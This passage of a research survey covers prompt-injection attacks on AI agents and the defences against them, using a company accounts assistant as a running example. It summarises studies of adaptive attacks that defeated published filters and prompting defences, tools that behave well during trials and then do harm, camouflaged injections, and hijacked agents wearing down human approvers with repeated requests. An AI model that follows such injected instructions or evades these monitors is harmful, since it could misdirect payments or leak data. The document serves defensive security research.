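A reach map contains no opinions at all. Suppose a company connects the accounts assistant in the simplest way, with the manager's login. Its map of who can call what would look like this:

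```
accounts assistant --> mailbox
                   --> supplier record
                   --> customer database
                   --> currency converter
                   --> payment server --> bank account
```

An attacker who hijacks the assistant can reach the other six nodes, but one who controls only the currency converter can apparently reach none, because no arrow leaves it.

That second count is wrong because it leaves out the text the converter returns. This text goes into the model's context, where it may change what the assistant does next, so the map needs an arrow from every tool back to the assistant. With that arrow, the converter can reach the assistant and, through it, the five remaining nodes, which makes six again. This is an example of Hardy's confused deputy problem. The mailbox has the same reach, and so does anyone who can email it.

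Two changes would shrink the map:

| Set-up | Nodes that a malicious converter can reach |
|---|---|
| The assistant uses the manager's login | 6 |
| The assistant has no access to the customer database | 5 |
| The harness also discards everything in the converter's reply except one number | 0 |

Even in the last row, a false exchange rate could change the amount of a payment.

Counting nodes is also crude because a separate payments agent adds a node to the map even though it reduces the damage if its token covers only one payment to one supplier. The map should therefore label each arrow with what it permits. A company can draw such a map from its own settings, without any standard or outside cooperation, so for a firm with one or two agents it is probably more useful than a vouching graph.

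### Finding a compromised agent from its messages

Some systems contain many agents that discuss a task and build on one another's answers. If an attacker hijacks one of them, it can mislead the rest while its identity and permissions remain in order. In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for such an agent in the pattern of the conversation. After each round, their system does the following:

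1. It turns each agent's messages into a list of numbers that represents their meaning.
2. It builds a graph with the agents as nodes and the messages between them as links.
3. A graph neural network, a model that judges each node partly by its neighbours, estimates how likely each agent is to be compromised.
4. The system cuts the outgoing links of the suspects, so the other agents no longer receive their messages.

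The researchers planted attackers among agents that were answering quiz questions, then measured the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious output. In one test, GPT-4o-mini agents answered commonsense questions in a star layout, with one agent at the centre. The share of bad output rose from 29.06% in the opening round to 48.75% after three rounds of discussion. With G-Safeguard it ended at 29.06%, so the defence prevented the spread but left the original errors in place. The detector was trained on groups of eight agents but also worked in a group of 65, where it cut the final share from 50.77% to 11.54%.

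The detector had mixed results against attacks through tools. For GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain, the share fell from 36.54% to 2.96%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, it rose in all four layouts tested, for example from 16.67% to 25.00% in the star. The detector was trained only on GPT-4o-mini's conversations, which may explain the increase. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the detector can't prevent the first compromise. In a quiz, that means one wrong answer, but a payment agent might send the money in the same round.

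In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) judge the messages themselves. Their method uses attention, the weights that set how much each earlier word contributes to a language model's next step. They collected more than 20,000 messages, most of them with exactly one fault: a false fact, bad logic, irrelevance, bias, vagueness or poor writing. Different faults produced different attention patterns in the model that read the messages. They trained six small statistical classifiers on these patterns, and the system blocks a message if any classifier's score is too high.

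It also keeps a record of every agent. If the system has flagged more than 80% of an agent's messages over the last 20 queries, it removes the agent.

The filter caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages in the main tests, and wrongly flagged about 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack. One attack altered messages so that the group refused to do its work. On physics questions, with every agent connected to every other, the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time without a defence, 23.5% with the filter, and 1.4% when the system also removed suspect agents. Gains against planted errors were smaller. In the same layout, one such attack raised the rate of wrong answers to 74.5%, and the filter lowered it to 49.1%. The rate was 39.6% with no attack and no filter.

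The removal rule caught every malicious agent and removed no honest ones, but the attackers in these tests misbehaved persistently. An agent that lied in one message out of twenty would have a rate of 5%, far below the limit. He and colleagues argue that the filter would still catch bad messages from attackers who first behave well to earn trust, but they did not test this.

The filter would struggle to catch a false account number, because the message containing it can be clear, relevant and well written. Only the fact check could catch it, and that was the weakest of the six checks, wrongly flagging a third of sound messages. He and colleagues therefore send uncertain cases to a model that can search the web, but a web search is unlikely to find the paper supplier's account number.

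### Tools that earn trust and then abuse it

When trust depends on past conduct, an attacker has a reason to behave well for a while. *Trust No Tool*, by Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), studies malicious tools that work normally while an agent tries them out and do harm only when a later call meets a hidden condition. Its benchmark has 1,970 episodes, based on tasks from existing tests of agents. In each episode, the agent makes three trial calls and then proposes a final call, which a defence must allow or refuse. The benchmark also includes matched safe cases to test whether the defence refuses harmless calls.

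The researchers' own defence, VISTA-Guard, counts signs of trouble in the trial calls, such as warnings or results that don't match. It gives these counts and the details of the final call to a language model trained to estimate the risk.

| Defence | Malicious calls allowed | Normal calls refused |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard with its best model | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| VISTA-Guard on unfamiliar tools | 2.4% | 25.5% |
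| GPT-5.4 as a judge, with the full record | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| A trained model that sees only the final call | 4.5% | 89.0% |
| GuardAgent, an earlier defence | 100% | 0% |

VISTA-Guard does far better than the others, but on a benchmark where the trial calls can reveal the attack. In Yan and colleagues' worked example, two of the three trial calls reported that data had changed unexpectedly. A more careful attacker's tool would return clean results during the trial, leaving the defence little beyond the final call to judge. A model that saw only the final call refused 89% of normal requests. Yan and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence for later work.

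The postmark-mcp package would probably also have passed this kind of check, because its harmful update did not change the calls agents made.

### Does a vouch cover the message?

A relationship credential is deliberately narrow. According to Biometric Update's *First person credentials next solution in line to solve proof of personhood*, Alice confirms only that she knows Bob in a certain capacity and at a certain time. Her confirmation doesn't cover an email that Bob's agent sends next month.

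Bob may not have written that email either. Suppose the paper supplier's agent reads a customer complaint containing a planted instruction and copies the text into a message to the accounts assistant. The instruction reaches the assistant even though the supplier is honest, its relationships are real and its score is high.

A company should therefore not let a supplier's good reputation change a message's label from untrusted to trusted, as FIDES uses those terms. If many companies did so, an attacker who hijacked one popular supplier's agent could steer all of its customers' assistants. Reputation is evidence about the supplier's past dealings and doesn't show whether this particular message should influence a payment.

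Supporters of vouching graphs can reply that they never claimed the graphs could check text, and that knowing the sender has other benefits, such as accountability. The Applied Social Media Lab reports that panellists at the Linux Foundation's events in February argued for a chain that links what a system does to the person who authorised it. Such a chain would help an investigator after an attack, and it might deter people within reach of the law, though it would do little to deter a foreign state.

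A shared membership credential also makes revocation simpler. A community that discovers a false member can withdraw the credential once, and every partner that checks it will find out. Otherwise, each company has to hear about the fraud separately.

The best argument for vouching graphs is that an assistant that reads email only from parties with a known relationship is open to far fewer attackers. At Fable 5.1's failure rate in Anthropic's tests, a filter that let through only fifteen of a thousand hostile emails would cut the chance that at least one succeeds from about 50% to about 1%. Those fifteen might be more dangerous than average, since they come through parties that the company trusts. The filter would also turn away honest new suppliers until somebody vouched for them.

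That calculation is only an illustration. The trial figures from LF Decentralized Trust cover the number of connections and messages, not whether the graph reduces prompt injection. The improvements that Wang and He and their colleagues report come from closed groups of agents, where one operator can see every message, so they are not evidence about an open graph between strangers.

### The three attacks on the accounts assistant

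In attack A, a stranger's email asks for the customer list. A filter based on relationships would discard the email unless a known party passed it on. The reach map is a better defence because it shows the path from the mailbox through the assistant to the customer database. Removing the link between the assistant and the database stops the attack, no matter who sends the email.

Whether the company can detect attack B depends on how the false account number arrives. If the thief poses as the supplier and emails the company, the email lacks the relationship credential that the real supplier would have, so the company can reject it. If the thief alters the invoice on a system that the supplier's agent reads, the agent may send the wrong number itself. The credential is then valid and the supplier's score is good, so only a comparison with the supplier record or the bank's credential would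 reveal the change.

A trust graph could make attack C worse. Criminals who control the supplier's mailbox and key may also be able to use its relationship credentials, and they inherit whatever score it has earned. If the company had rewarded years of good dealings with a higher payment limit or fewer approvals, the criminals would benefit from those too, so a good score should never relax the checks on a new account number. Once the supplier notices the theft, its trust community can warn all of its customers at the same time, which may protect those that have not yet paid.

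## How well do the defences hold against an attacker who knows them?

Researchers who publish a defence usually test it on a fixed set of attacks, such as those in AgentDojo. But real attackers can read the paper, often download the code, and keep changing their text until something works.

Even a small change of style can make injections succeed against a model that had resisted them. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, followed none of the 90 standard injections. When another model rewrote the planted text to sound like the business document around it, 14.4% of the attacks succeeded. The rewriting model was given the document but no information about any defence, so this was a fairly mild attack.

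### Twelve defences that failed

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

The attacks used an existing method, a loop that proposes wordings, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and starts the next round from the best ones. In some tests a language model proposed the wordings, and in others a program used the target model's internal numbers to choose words. More than 500 people also took part in an online contest. In one comparison, they beat the defence in every scenario, while the fixed attack beat it in none.

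The defences were of four kinds. The results for training, filters and secret tests are as Narisetty and colleagues summarise them.

| Kind | How it is supposed to work | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra text marks which passages to distrust, or repeats the user's request after them | Above 95% for two defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching |
| Training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | 96% for one defence, MetaSecAlign |
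| Filters | A separate model looks for attacks in incoming text | Above 90% for PromptGuard and Model Armor |
| Secret tests | The system gives a model a secret instruction and checks whether the incoming text distracts it | These also failed |

The two prompting defences had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without prompting defences. Many successful attacks presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to take before finishing the user's task, so reminding the model of that task didn't help.

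The attackers behind these percentages could practise on the defended system first, with a lot of computing power, and some could see inside the model, so the figures don't mean that 95 out of 100 hostile emails would hijack the accounts assistant. A thief can't normally practise on a company's own assistant without somebody noticing, but may be able to buy the same product and practise on that. Some of the twelve defences were built against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so their results are weaker evidence about poisoned emails.

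All four kinds of defence, including the filters, depend on a model recognising or resisting hostile text. The twelve defences attacked did not include systems like Progent, CaMeL or FIDES, which check actions with ordinary software. Five of the fourteen people who wrote the paper had also worked on CaMeL, so they surely knew of this alternative.

### An adaptive attack on Progent

When a defence checks an agent's actions, fooling the model isn't enough, because the call it produces still has to satisfy a rule. The attacker must either find a harmful call that the rules allow or get the rules changed.

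Narisetty and colleagues tried the second route against Progent, whose rules for tool calls come partly from a language model. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as harmless and already approved, to try to get the policy-writing model to add it to the permitted calls. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, served as both the agent and the policy writer. The researchers took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, paired each task with every attacker goal in its setting, and ran the full test three times.

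| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent held up against the adaptive attack, which did worse on average than the standard one. That is a bit suspicious, because an attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the standard attack and so should do at least as well. Narisetty and colleagues think the gentler wording meant for the policy writer also made the agent less likely to obey. So the 2.6% may be due more to the weakness of the attack than to Progent.

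The office workspace can't be used to judge Progent, because the undefended agent never fell for an attack there. Excluding that workspace, the average attack success rate was 38.7% with no defence, and with Progent it was 6.4% under the standard attack and 4.0% under the adaptive one. The agent also completed fewer of its tasks under attack, 27.1% with Progent compared with 45.2% without it, and an agent that stops working early has fewer chances to do harm.

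The result also calls for caution because the test used one weak model and one attack template. The three runs had identical settings, so they show that the result is repeatable but not that it would hold for other tasks. The researchers did not try an automated search for more effective attack wordings, or an attack that used only calls the policy already allowed. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. They acknowledge nearly all of these limitations and describe the result as one small data point.

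### Four monitors of increasing strictness

A larger comparison suggests that the quality of the check matters a great deal. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) built a simulated workplace with 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five of the tools read information and seven change something, such as by sending an email or adjusting an industrial control. A program independent of the defences examines what the agent did in each run and decides whether the user's request authorised it.

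The researchers wrote four reference monitors and tested each one on 33 variants of harmful calls that would have worked without a defence. This part of the study involved no language model.

| Monitor | What it checks | Harmful variants admitted, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allow-list | Whether the task may use this tool | 27 |
| Simple value checks | The values in the call as well | 18 |
| Hardened value checks | The same, but written to withstand tricks with how a value is formatted | 6 |
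| Task-bound permissions | Whether this task permits this exact kind of call, and whether confidential data would leave | 1 |

The gap between 18 and 6 comes from the sort of mistake any programmer might make. Suppose a payment rule checks that the paper supplier's account number appears in the account field. A field containing that number and a second one would pass. A better rule would check that the field contains only that number, but a product brochure would describe both rules the same way.

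#### Results with real models

Aljumaily and colleagues then ran the tasks with two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Each combination of defence and model got 156 attack episodes. The figures here are the share of episodes in which the attacker's goal was carried out.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| A warning in the model's instructions | 65% | 55% |
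| Marked outside text and a detector | 10% | 0% |
| Tool allow-list | 42% | 67% |
| Simple value checks | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened value checks | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound permissions | 1.3% | 7.7% |

With the strictest monitor in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes and the larger one in 84%, but the monitor prevented nearly all of the damage.

The larger model did worse here, probably because it was better at following instructions of any kind. The monitor also helped the smaller model when nobody was attacking. On its own, that model made unauthorised calls in 40% of ordinary episodes. The strictest monitor blocked those calls and raised the share of tasks completed from 50% to 71%.

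For the larger model, the detector did better than the strictest monitor, with no successful attacks. That result alone is not enough reason to choose the detector, because the test used fixed attacks that did not adapt to the defence, and Nasr and colleagues broke detectors of this general type. For both models, every attack the monitor admitted came from a single task, in which the user had asked for a status report about pressure and the attack made the agent write a false one. The monitor allowed it because both the report and its destination were permitted.

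The 156 episodes covered 13 tasks, presumably with twelve episodes each. The monitor admitted twelve attacks on the larger model, which would be every episode of that one task. If so, the 7.7% comes from the monitor failing every time on that task and never on the others. Neither more attempts nor a better check on the format of the values would have changed that rate.

Some of the monitor's success came from the design of the test. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor's list of permitted calls was the same list the judging program used to decide what the user had authorised. A company writing its own rules would leave something out. The two models are also very small by current standards, and nobody adapted the attacks to the monitors.

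#### Results from the simulation

The rest of their findings come from a simulation in which a formula decides whether the model obeys an attack. The formula assumes that warnings and detectors get weaker with every attempt, so the finding that a persistent attacker eventually beats all of them is largely built in. When the researchers measured how often a real model obeyed attacks, they had to reject the formula. One style of attack worked half the time, while another, which they had ranked as stronger, worked 4% of the time.

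The simulation is more useful for testing what happens if the attacker completely controls the model. In that case, the strictest monitor let attacks through in 23.1% of episodes, but no severe actions, such as changing an industrial control. Adding warnings and a detector didn't change that worst case. However, the test scores severity by tool, so writing a file counts as 3 out of 10 whatever the file contains. In a real plant, writing a false pressure reading could be much more serious than that.

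All the results on human approval are simulated too. The simulated reviewer spots a harmful request with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

where *L* is the average number of approval requests in an ordinary task and *k* counts the attacker's earlier attempts and requests. If *L* is 0.6, the reviewer catches about 74% of harmful requests at first and about 36% after ten earlier ones. These numbers are guesses about tired people, and nobody measured them.

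With a reviewer and no monitor, a hijacked model that kept asking for approval got a severe action approved in every episode. A limit of one request per episode, with automatic refusal after that, reduced this to 17.3% of episodes, and a limit of two reduced it to 37.4%. With the strictest monitor in place, asking the reviewer about severe actions made no difference, because the monitor had already refused them. But asking about every change the agent made after reading outside text cut successful attacks from 23.1% to 8.7%.

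The percentages depend on the formula, but the effect of repeated requests probably doesn't. Anyone who can ask a tired person the same question without limit will eventually get approval. The manager of the accounts assistant would be better off with a rule that suspends the task after two refused payments.

### Tests with less predictable work

A benchmark score can be misleading because of the attacker or because the user's tasks are too easy to defend. If a task needs only the steps that its request implies, a defence can score very well by refusing everything else.

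Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing the agent to change its plan. Costa and colleagues, who built FIDES, found more in AgentDojo's banking tasks alone, but they used a different definition. AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 attack cases. Every task requires a change of plan and contains at least one honest instruction from a third party that the agent has to follow, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and offer the agent 33 tools instead of 20.

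The attack itself is a standard one from AgentDojo, so this is a test of realistic work and not of adaptive attackers. Even so, Li and colleagues found no defence that they considered fit for use:

- CaMeL writes its program before it reads anything, so it can't take a step that only becomes necessary later.
- DRIFT also starts from a plan, and has a second check that can approve departures from it. It still lost much of its usefulness.
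- Progent had trouble writing accurate rules for so many tools, and blocked calls that the task needed.
- Two filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, could not tell helpful instructions from hostile ones, and their agents completed almost nothing.
- Prompting defences interfered less but let too many attacks through.

*DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks in any setting and that every defence did poorly. It ranks DRIFT above Progent for both security and useful work, but DRIFT's developers have an obvious interest in that comparison.

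In this test, CaMeL's agent completes no tasks and therefore leaks nothing, so its guarantee holds but is of little use. The result shows that some of the good scores on AgentDojo depended on tasks that suited the defence, not that an attacker can get past it. Planning branches in advance for likely surprises, as Foerster and colleagues did for agents that use a screen, might let the agent complete some of these tasks.

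The monthly payment run is more like AgentDojo's tasks, because its steps hardly change. But suppose the courier emails customers to ask that they now download their invoices from a website. The instruction is honest, but it comes in an untrusted email, so a filter that removes instructions would delete it. A fixed program would have no step for it. The assistant would need to stop and ask what to do.

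### Requests, proofs and payments

If a monitor blocks a bad call, an observer who looks only at the final result sees a safe system, while one who looks at the model's output sees a dangerous agent. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, measure the two separately. In their tasks, an agent receives a claim, for example that a manager has approved a $100 expense, and decides whether to request the payment. The payment tool then checks a signed proof of the approval. It accepts the proof only if all of these hold:

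- the signatures cover this exact claim and action;
- the proof is recent enough;
- the people who signed include a group that the policy accepts.

In one study the proofs were invalid, so no payment should have gone through.

| Model | Requested the action anyway | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

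The zeros in the last column are expected, because the tool was programmed to refuse invalid proofs. The middle column is more informative because it shows how much the agents would differ without that check. A company that tested only the complete system would find all four agents equally safe. If someone later connected one of them to a tool without the check, the risk would depend heavily on which agent it was.

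In an older part of their study, Zhu and colleagues also found that Claude and Nemotron were more willing to act on a claim signed with authenticated, delegated authority. Their willingness rose by 33 to 42 percentage points when the claim was false, and by a similar amount when it was true. The agents had no way to see whether a claim was true, so the signature made them more trusting without making them better at telling true claims from false ones.

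A tool's check has the same blind spot. Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut of an action *x* as the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to produce an acceptable proof of a false claim:

κ(x) = min |Q|, over all groups Q that the policy accepts

The smallest number of keys an attacker needs to satisfy the policy, κ, is 1 if one signature is enough and 2 if the policy requires signatures from any two of three managers. In a test with Llama on 80 tasks, no false claim led to an action when the attacker held fewer than κ keys, but every false claim did when the attacker held κ or more.

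That sharp step is partly due to how the test was set up. Llama was the only model to pass the entry checks, which excluded others for behaving too cautiously. The tasks are also synthetic, and an attempt to test all the stages together failed for technical reasons. The arithmetic of κ doesn't depend on any of this, but it does require the keys to be held separately, so two keys stored on the same laptop count as one.

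### A complete architecture on paper

Combining all these parts may not produce a very strong defence. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that includes most of them: decentralised identifiers, verifiable credentials, a directory of agents, short-lived permissions, isolated environments, trust scores and detailed logs. The design is meant to counter a planted instruction that stays in an agent's memory and takes effect weeks later, when some event triggers it.

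They claim a provable limit on such attacks. If an attack would succeed with probability ε without any defence, and layer *i* detects it with probability dᵢ, then with *k* layers

P(success) ≤ ε × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₖ)

Three layers that each catch 90% of attacks would let through one in a thousand if they failed independently. If the same attacks fool all three, one in ten gets through. In this design the layers share the same trust scores and adjust their behaviour to one another's findings, which is good reason to expect them to fail together. An attacker who knows the defence will also look for text that gets past all of them. Nobody measured how often any layer detects an attack, so the formula has no values for dᵢ.

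The only detailed measurements are of a component that compares an agent's behaviour with its usual pattern. Huang and colleagues compressed it, cutting its memory use from 42.7 to 15.1 megabytes and its running time from 8.2 to 3.1 milliseconds. Its accuracy, on a common measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.94 to 0.93. These results are useful if the component works against real attackers, but they aren't evidence that it does.

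Other parts of the paper give estimates and targets rather than measured results. One table rates the remaining risk of nine threats from "negligible" to "medium", based on the system designers' own judgement. Another sets targets for a test, such as missing fewer than 5% of triggers, but gives no outcomes. A prototype can register agents, score them and look for suspicious chains of actions, but the paper gives no attack success rate for it. The prototype uses Google's Gemini model to produce the trust scores, so an attacker may be able to influence a score through the record that Gemini reads.

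The design gives agents with high trust scores a less restricted environment, so an attacker who hijacks one would face the weakest controls.

### Permitted actions with false content

The false pressure report is the clearest example of something that no monitor of this kind can stop. Let *A* be the set of calls that the policy permits, and *H* the set of calls that would do harm. A perfect monitor guarantees that every call the agent makes is in *A*. The attacker can still use any call in

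A ∩ H

The company can shrink this set only by permitting less or by adding new facts so that the policy can distinguish harmful calls from useful ones. Checking the calls more carefully doesn't make the set smaller.

An attacker can also manipulate the agent's judgement. If a company lets the assistant decide whether an invoice matches the goods ordered, a criminal could steer that decision by adding a few lines that read like an accountant's note and contain no command. Pai tested a similar kind of attack. In financial tasks, camouflaged text misled undefended models in 27% to 33% of trials. Of 141 successful attacks across the whole study, 91 produced an answer with exactly the same structure as an honest one, so a reader would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

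The best prompting defence Pai tried was to have another model first rewrite each document in neutral language. Across all subjects, this reduced attack success from 14–22% to 3–10%, but in finance up to 13% of attacks still succeeded. The documents were synthetic and a language model judged the results, so the exact rates may not carry over to real invoices. Rewriting also keeps the facts in a document, so it would preserve a thief's account number.

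In attack C, once an employee has put the criminals' account on the supplier record, a false invoice works without a planted instruction or a trick with formats. The payment would go through every time, so the maximum loss is a more useful measure than the attack success rate. If the assistant's token allows payments of up to £5,000 each and £20,000 in total, the criminals can take up to £20,000 before the token expires, however skilled they are. The company can lower that limit without knowing their methods.

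The company can also raise the authority cut. A policy that accepts the supplier's signature alone has a cut of 1, because one key is enough to authorise payment, and the criminals already hold it. If payment also requires the company's warehouse to sign that the paper arrived, the criminals need a second key or a dishonest clerk. This works only if somebody in the warehouse checks that the paper is there. An agent that signed for every delivery mentioned in a correctly signed supplier message would give the criminals the second signature.

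## What do the defences cost?

Most of the defences add work. For example, if the warehouse has to sign for every delivery before the company pays, somebody has to count the paper. The agent may leave tasks unfinished, use the model more or take longer. People have to write the rules and answer requests for approval, and the company may need new servers and staff who can run them.

### Tasks the agent no longer finishes

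CaMeL has one of the smallest reported losses in task completion. An agent using it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues attribute both figures to o3, an OpenAI model that was strong for its time.

FIDES, which relies on labels, lost far more with the older GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues measured these completion rates with no attack present:

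| AgentDojo setting | Undefended agent | FIDES with its checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% |

The completion rate, weighted by the number of tasks in each setting, falls from about 82% to 52%. Some failures are deliberate, but in others GPT-4o confused the names of hidden variables or made a needless tool call that tainted its context. A better model makes fewer such mistakes. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

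*RTBAS* (2025) describes a system that also uses labels but tries to apply them less broadly. Before each step, the system estimates which earlier passages the step depends on and hides any others with stricter labels. If the labels still forbid the resulting tool call, it asks the user. One version uses a language model to make the estimate, and the other uses a small classifier based on the model's attention patterns. Without an attack, task completion fell by 10% and 7.4% respectively. On the Slack tasks, many of which involve acting on text from untrusted websites, it fell to 22% and 33%. The test skipped every forbidden call, so completion would have been higher with a real user who approved the harmless ones.

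Progent's rules for tool calls barely reduced task completion when Shi and colleagues tested them with GPT-4o. In Narisetty and colleagues' test with a small open model, completion under attack stayed at 31.9% on the bank tasks but fell from 47.5% to 20.8% on Slack and from 56.3% to 28.5% in the office workspace. The small model may have written the policies badly.

### The bill for extra model use

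Model providers charge by the token, which here means a short piece of text, not an access token. CaMeL uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the same two numbers for the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o. Because the numbers match exactly, the paper may be repeating CaMeL's own measurement.

Suppose a task uses 50,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens without a defence, at a price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. These are round numbers for illustration, and a company can substitute its own supplier's prices.

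| | Undefended | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 50,000 × $5 / 1,000,000 = $0.25 | 141,000 × $5 / 1,000,000 = $0.705 |
| Output | 2,000 × $25 / 1,000,000 = $0.05 | 5,460 × $25 / 1,000,000 = $0.137 |
| Total | $0.30 | $0.84 |

The extra 54 cents is trivial for a monthly payment run, but it comes to nearly $200,000 a year for a service that handles a thousand such tasks a day.

Unfinished tasks also cost money, because somebody has to do them by hand. Suppose each takes ten minutes at $30 an hour, or $5 a task. Over a hundred tasks, CaMeL's seven extra failures would cost $35 and its extra tokens $54. FIDES with GPT-4o would have about thirty extra failures, which would cost $150. A company that looked only at its model bill would therefore miss a large part of the expense.

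RTBAS roughly doubled the average cost of AgentDojo's bank tasks, from 1.5 cents to 2.8 cents with the classifier and 3.2 cents with the language model. These tasks are short, at about 2,700 tokens each without a defence, so the increase could be different for a long office task.

Agents that use a screen can need far more output tokens when defended. On 17 tasks in ordinary desktop software, Foerster and colleagues counted 13,120 output tokens without a defence and 456,105 with CaMeL, because the planning model writes many branches in advance. Input rose from 1.80 million tokens to 2.95 million. The defended runs allowed five attempts at each task, which probably explains part of the increase. They cost $5.40 in total, or about 32 cents a task. Adding a check that compares the picture of a web page with its underlying code raised the total to $11.57.

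### Why these figures don't give a ranking

Measurements of the same system disagree so much that if the company ranked the systems by overhead in one table, the order would depend on whose tests it chose.

| System | One test | Another test |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, tasks completed | 77% with o3, under attack | 35.4% with GPT-4o-mini, no attack |
| Progent, tasks completed | About the same as undefended, with GPT-4o | 27.1%, against 45.2% undefended, with Qwen2.5-7B under attack |
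| Progent, extra work | 1.2 times the running time | About 15 times as many model calls |

The 35.4% comes from *DRIFT*, which proposes a competing system. In the same comparison, CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens, Progent 2.60 million and DRIFT 2.37 million. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) also proposes a rival defence and is the source of Progent's figure of 1.2. It reports running times of 7.3 times the undefended time for DRIFT and 3.7 times for its own system. DRIFT therefore used the fewest tokens of the three in its developers' comparison but ran slowly in a competitor's test, and both results could be correct.

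The figure of fifteen times as many calls comes from Narisetty and colleagues, who had Progent use a model to draft and update its policy throughout each task. A call that only checks whether the policy needs changing can be much shorter than one that plans the next action, so the number of calls may rise much faster than the running time. Different settings for policy updates could also explain part of the gap.

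The baselines differ too. RTBAS and FIDES both use GPT-4o and AgentDojo, but their developers labelled the data themselves, by different rules, and stricter labels block more work. An attack can also make the undefended agent use more tokens, because it works on the attacker's task as well as the user's. This makes the defence's added token use look smaller. A company choosing between these systems would learn more from running two of them on fifty of its own tasks, with the model it plans to use, than from comparing published results.

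### Delay

Most of the delay comes from running models more often. RTBAS raised the average time for a bank task from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 or 9.7 seconds, depending on the version. *AttriGuard* (2026), a paper about a rival defence, reports that CaMeL took an average of 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 105 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B. It estimates CaMeL's delay at about 10 to 100 times that of an undefended agent. Such delays matter more when a person is waiting for the result than in an overnight payment run.

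Checking a call against fixed rules takes almost no time. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) measured between 78 and 832 nanoseconds for the decision itself. Looking up stored information, such as a running total of payments, takes longer, typically 0.1 to 5 milliseconds. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports at most 0.030 milliseconds for a gateway's decision, including two encrypted database writes.

The surrounding software adds more delay. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), the median time from receiving a request to logging it was 12.4 milliseconds over 10,000 simulated runs. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) measured a median of 53 milliseconds for a check by a cloud service, excluding network time. The same check took 174 milliseconds on a local machine because each check started a new Python program.

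Isolating tools has a start-up cost. *Cartograph* (2026) found that its gateway added only 5 milliseconds to a call, but that starting a fresh process for the tool took about 400 milliseconds and connecting to it through MCP another 250. These were ordinary processes, and a container or a stronger sandbox could take longer to start. The accounts assistant makes forty-one calls, so the delays would add up as follows:

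| Set-up | Added to each call | Added to the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Complete policy check with logging | 12.4 milliseconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Cloud check, without network time | 53 milliseconds | 2.2 seconds |
| Local check that starts a program each time | 174 milliseconds | 7.1 seconds |
| New tool process and connection for every call | 650 milliseconds | 27 seconds |

Keeping the tool's process running for the whole task would remove nearly all of the 27 seconds, though a compromised tool could then carry information from one invoice to the next.

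A badly designed gateway can add more delay than any of these. *GatewayBench* (2026) timed tool calls through several MCP gateways. Those that only forwarded each call took about 0.6 seconds, including the tool's own work, and two others took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Enkrypt took 2.6 to 5.4 seconds, and got slower as the number of tools grew, because it returned long lists of servers and tools on every call.

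There is less evidence on tokens and credentials. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) estimates that issuing a short-lived credential takes tens of milliseconds, but it doesn't give a separate figure for exchanging one token for a narrower one. For verifiable credentials, the nearest measurement is the share of under 1% in Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues' slow prototype, which doesn't show how long a check would take in a fast payment system.

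Small timings like these need careful interpretation. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) warns that its measurements cover whole operations, including different kinds of logging, so they don't show how much time authorisation adds. Measuring that would require timing the same operation with and without the authorisation check.

### Rules and infrastructure

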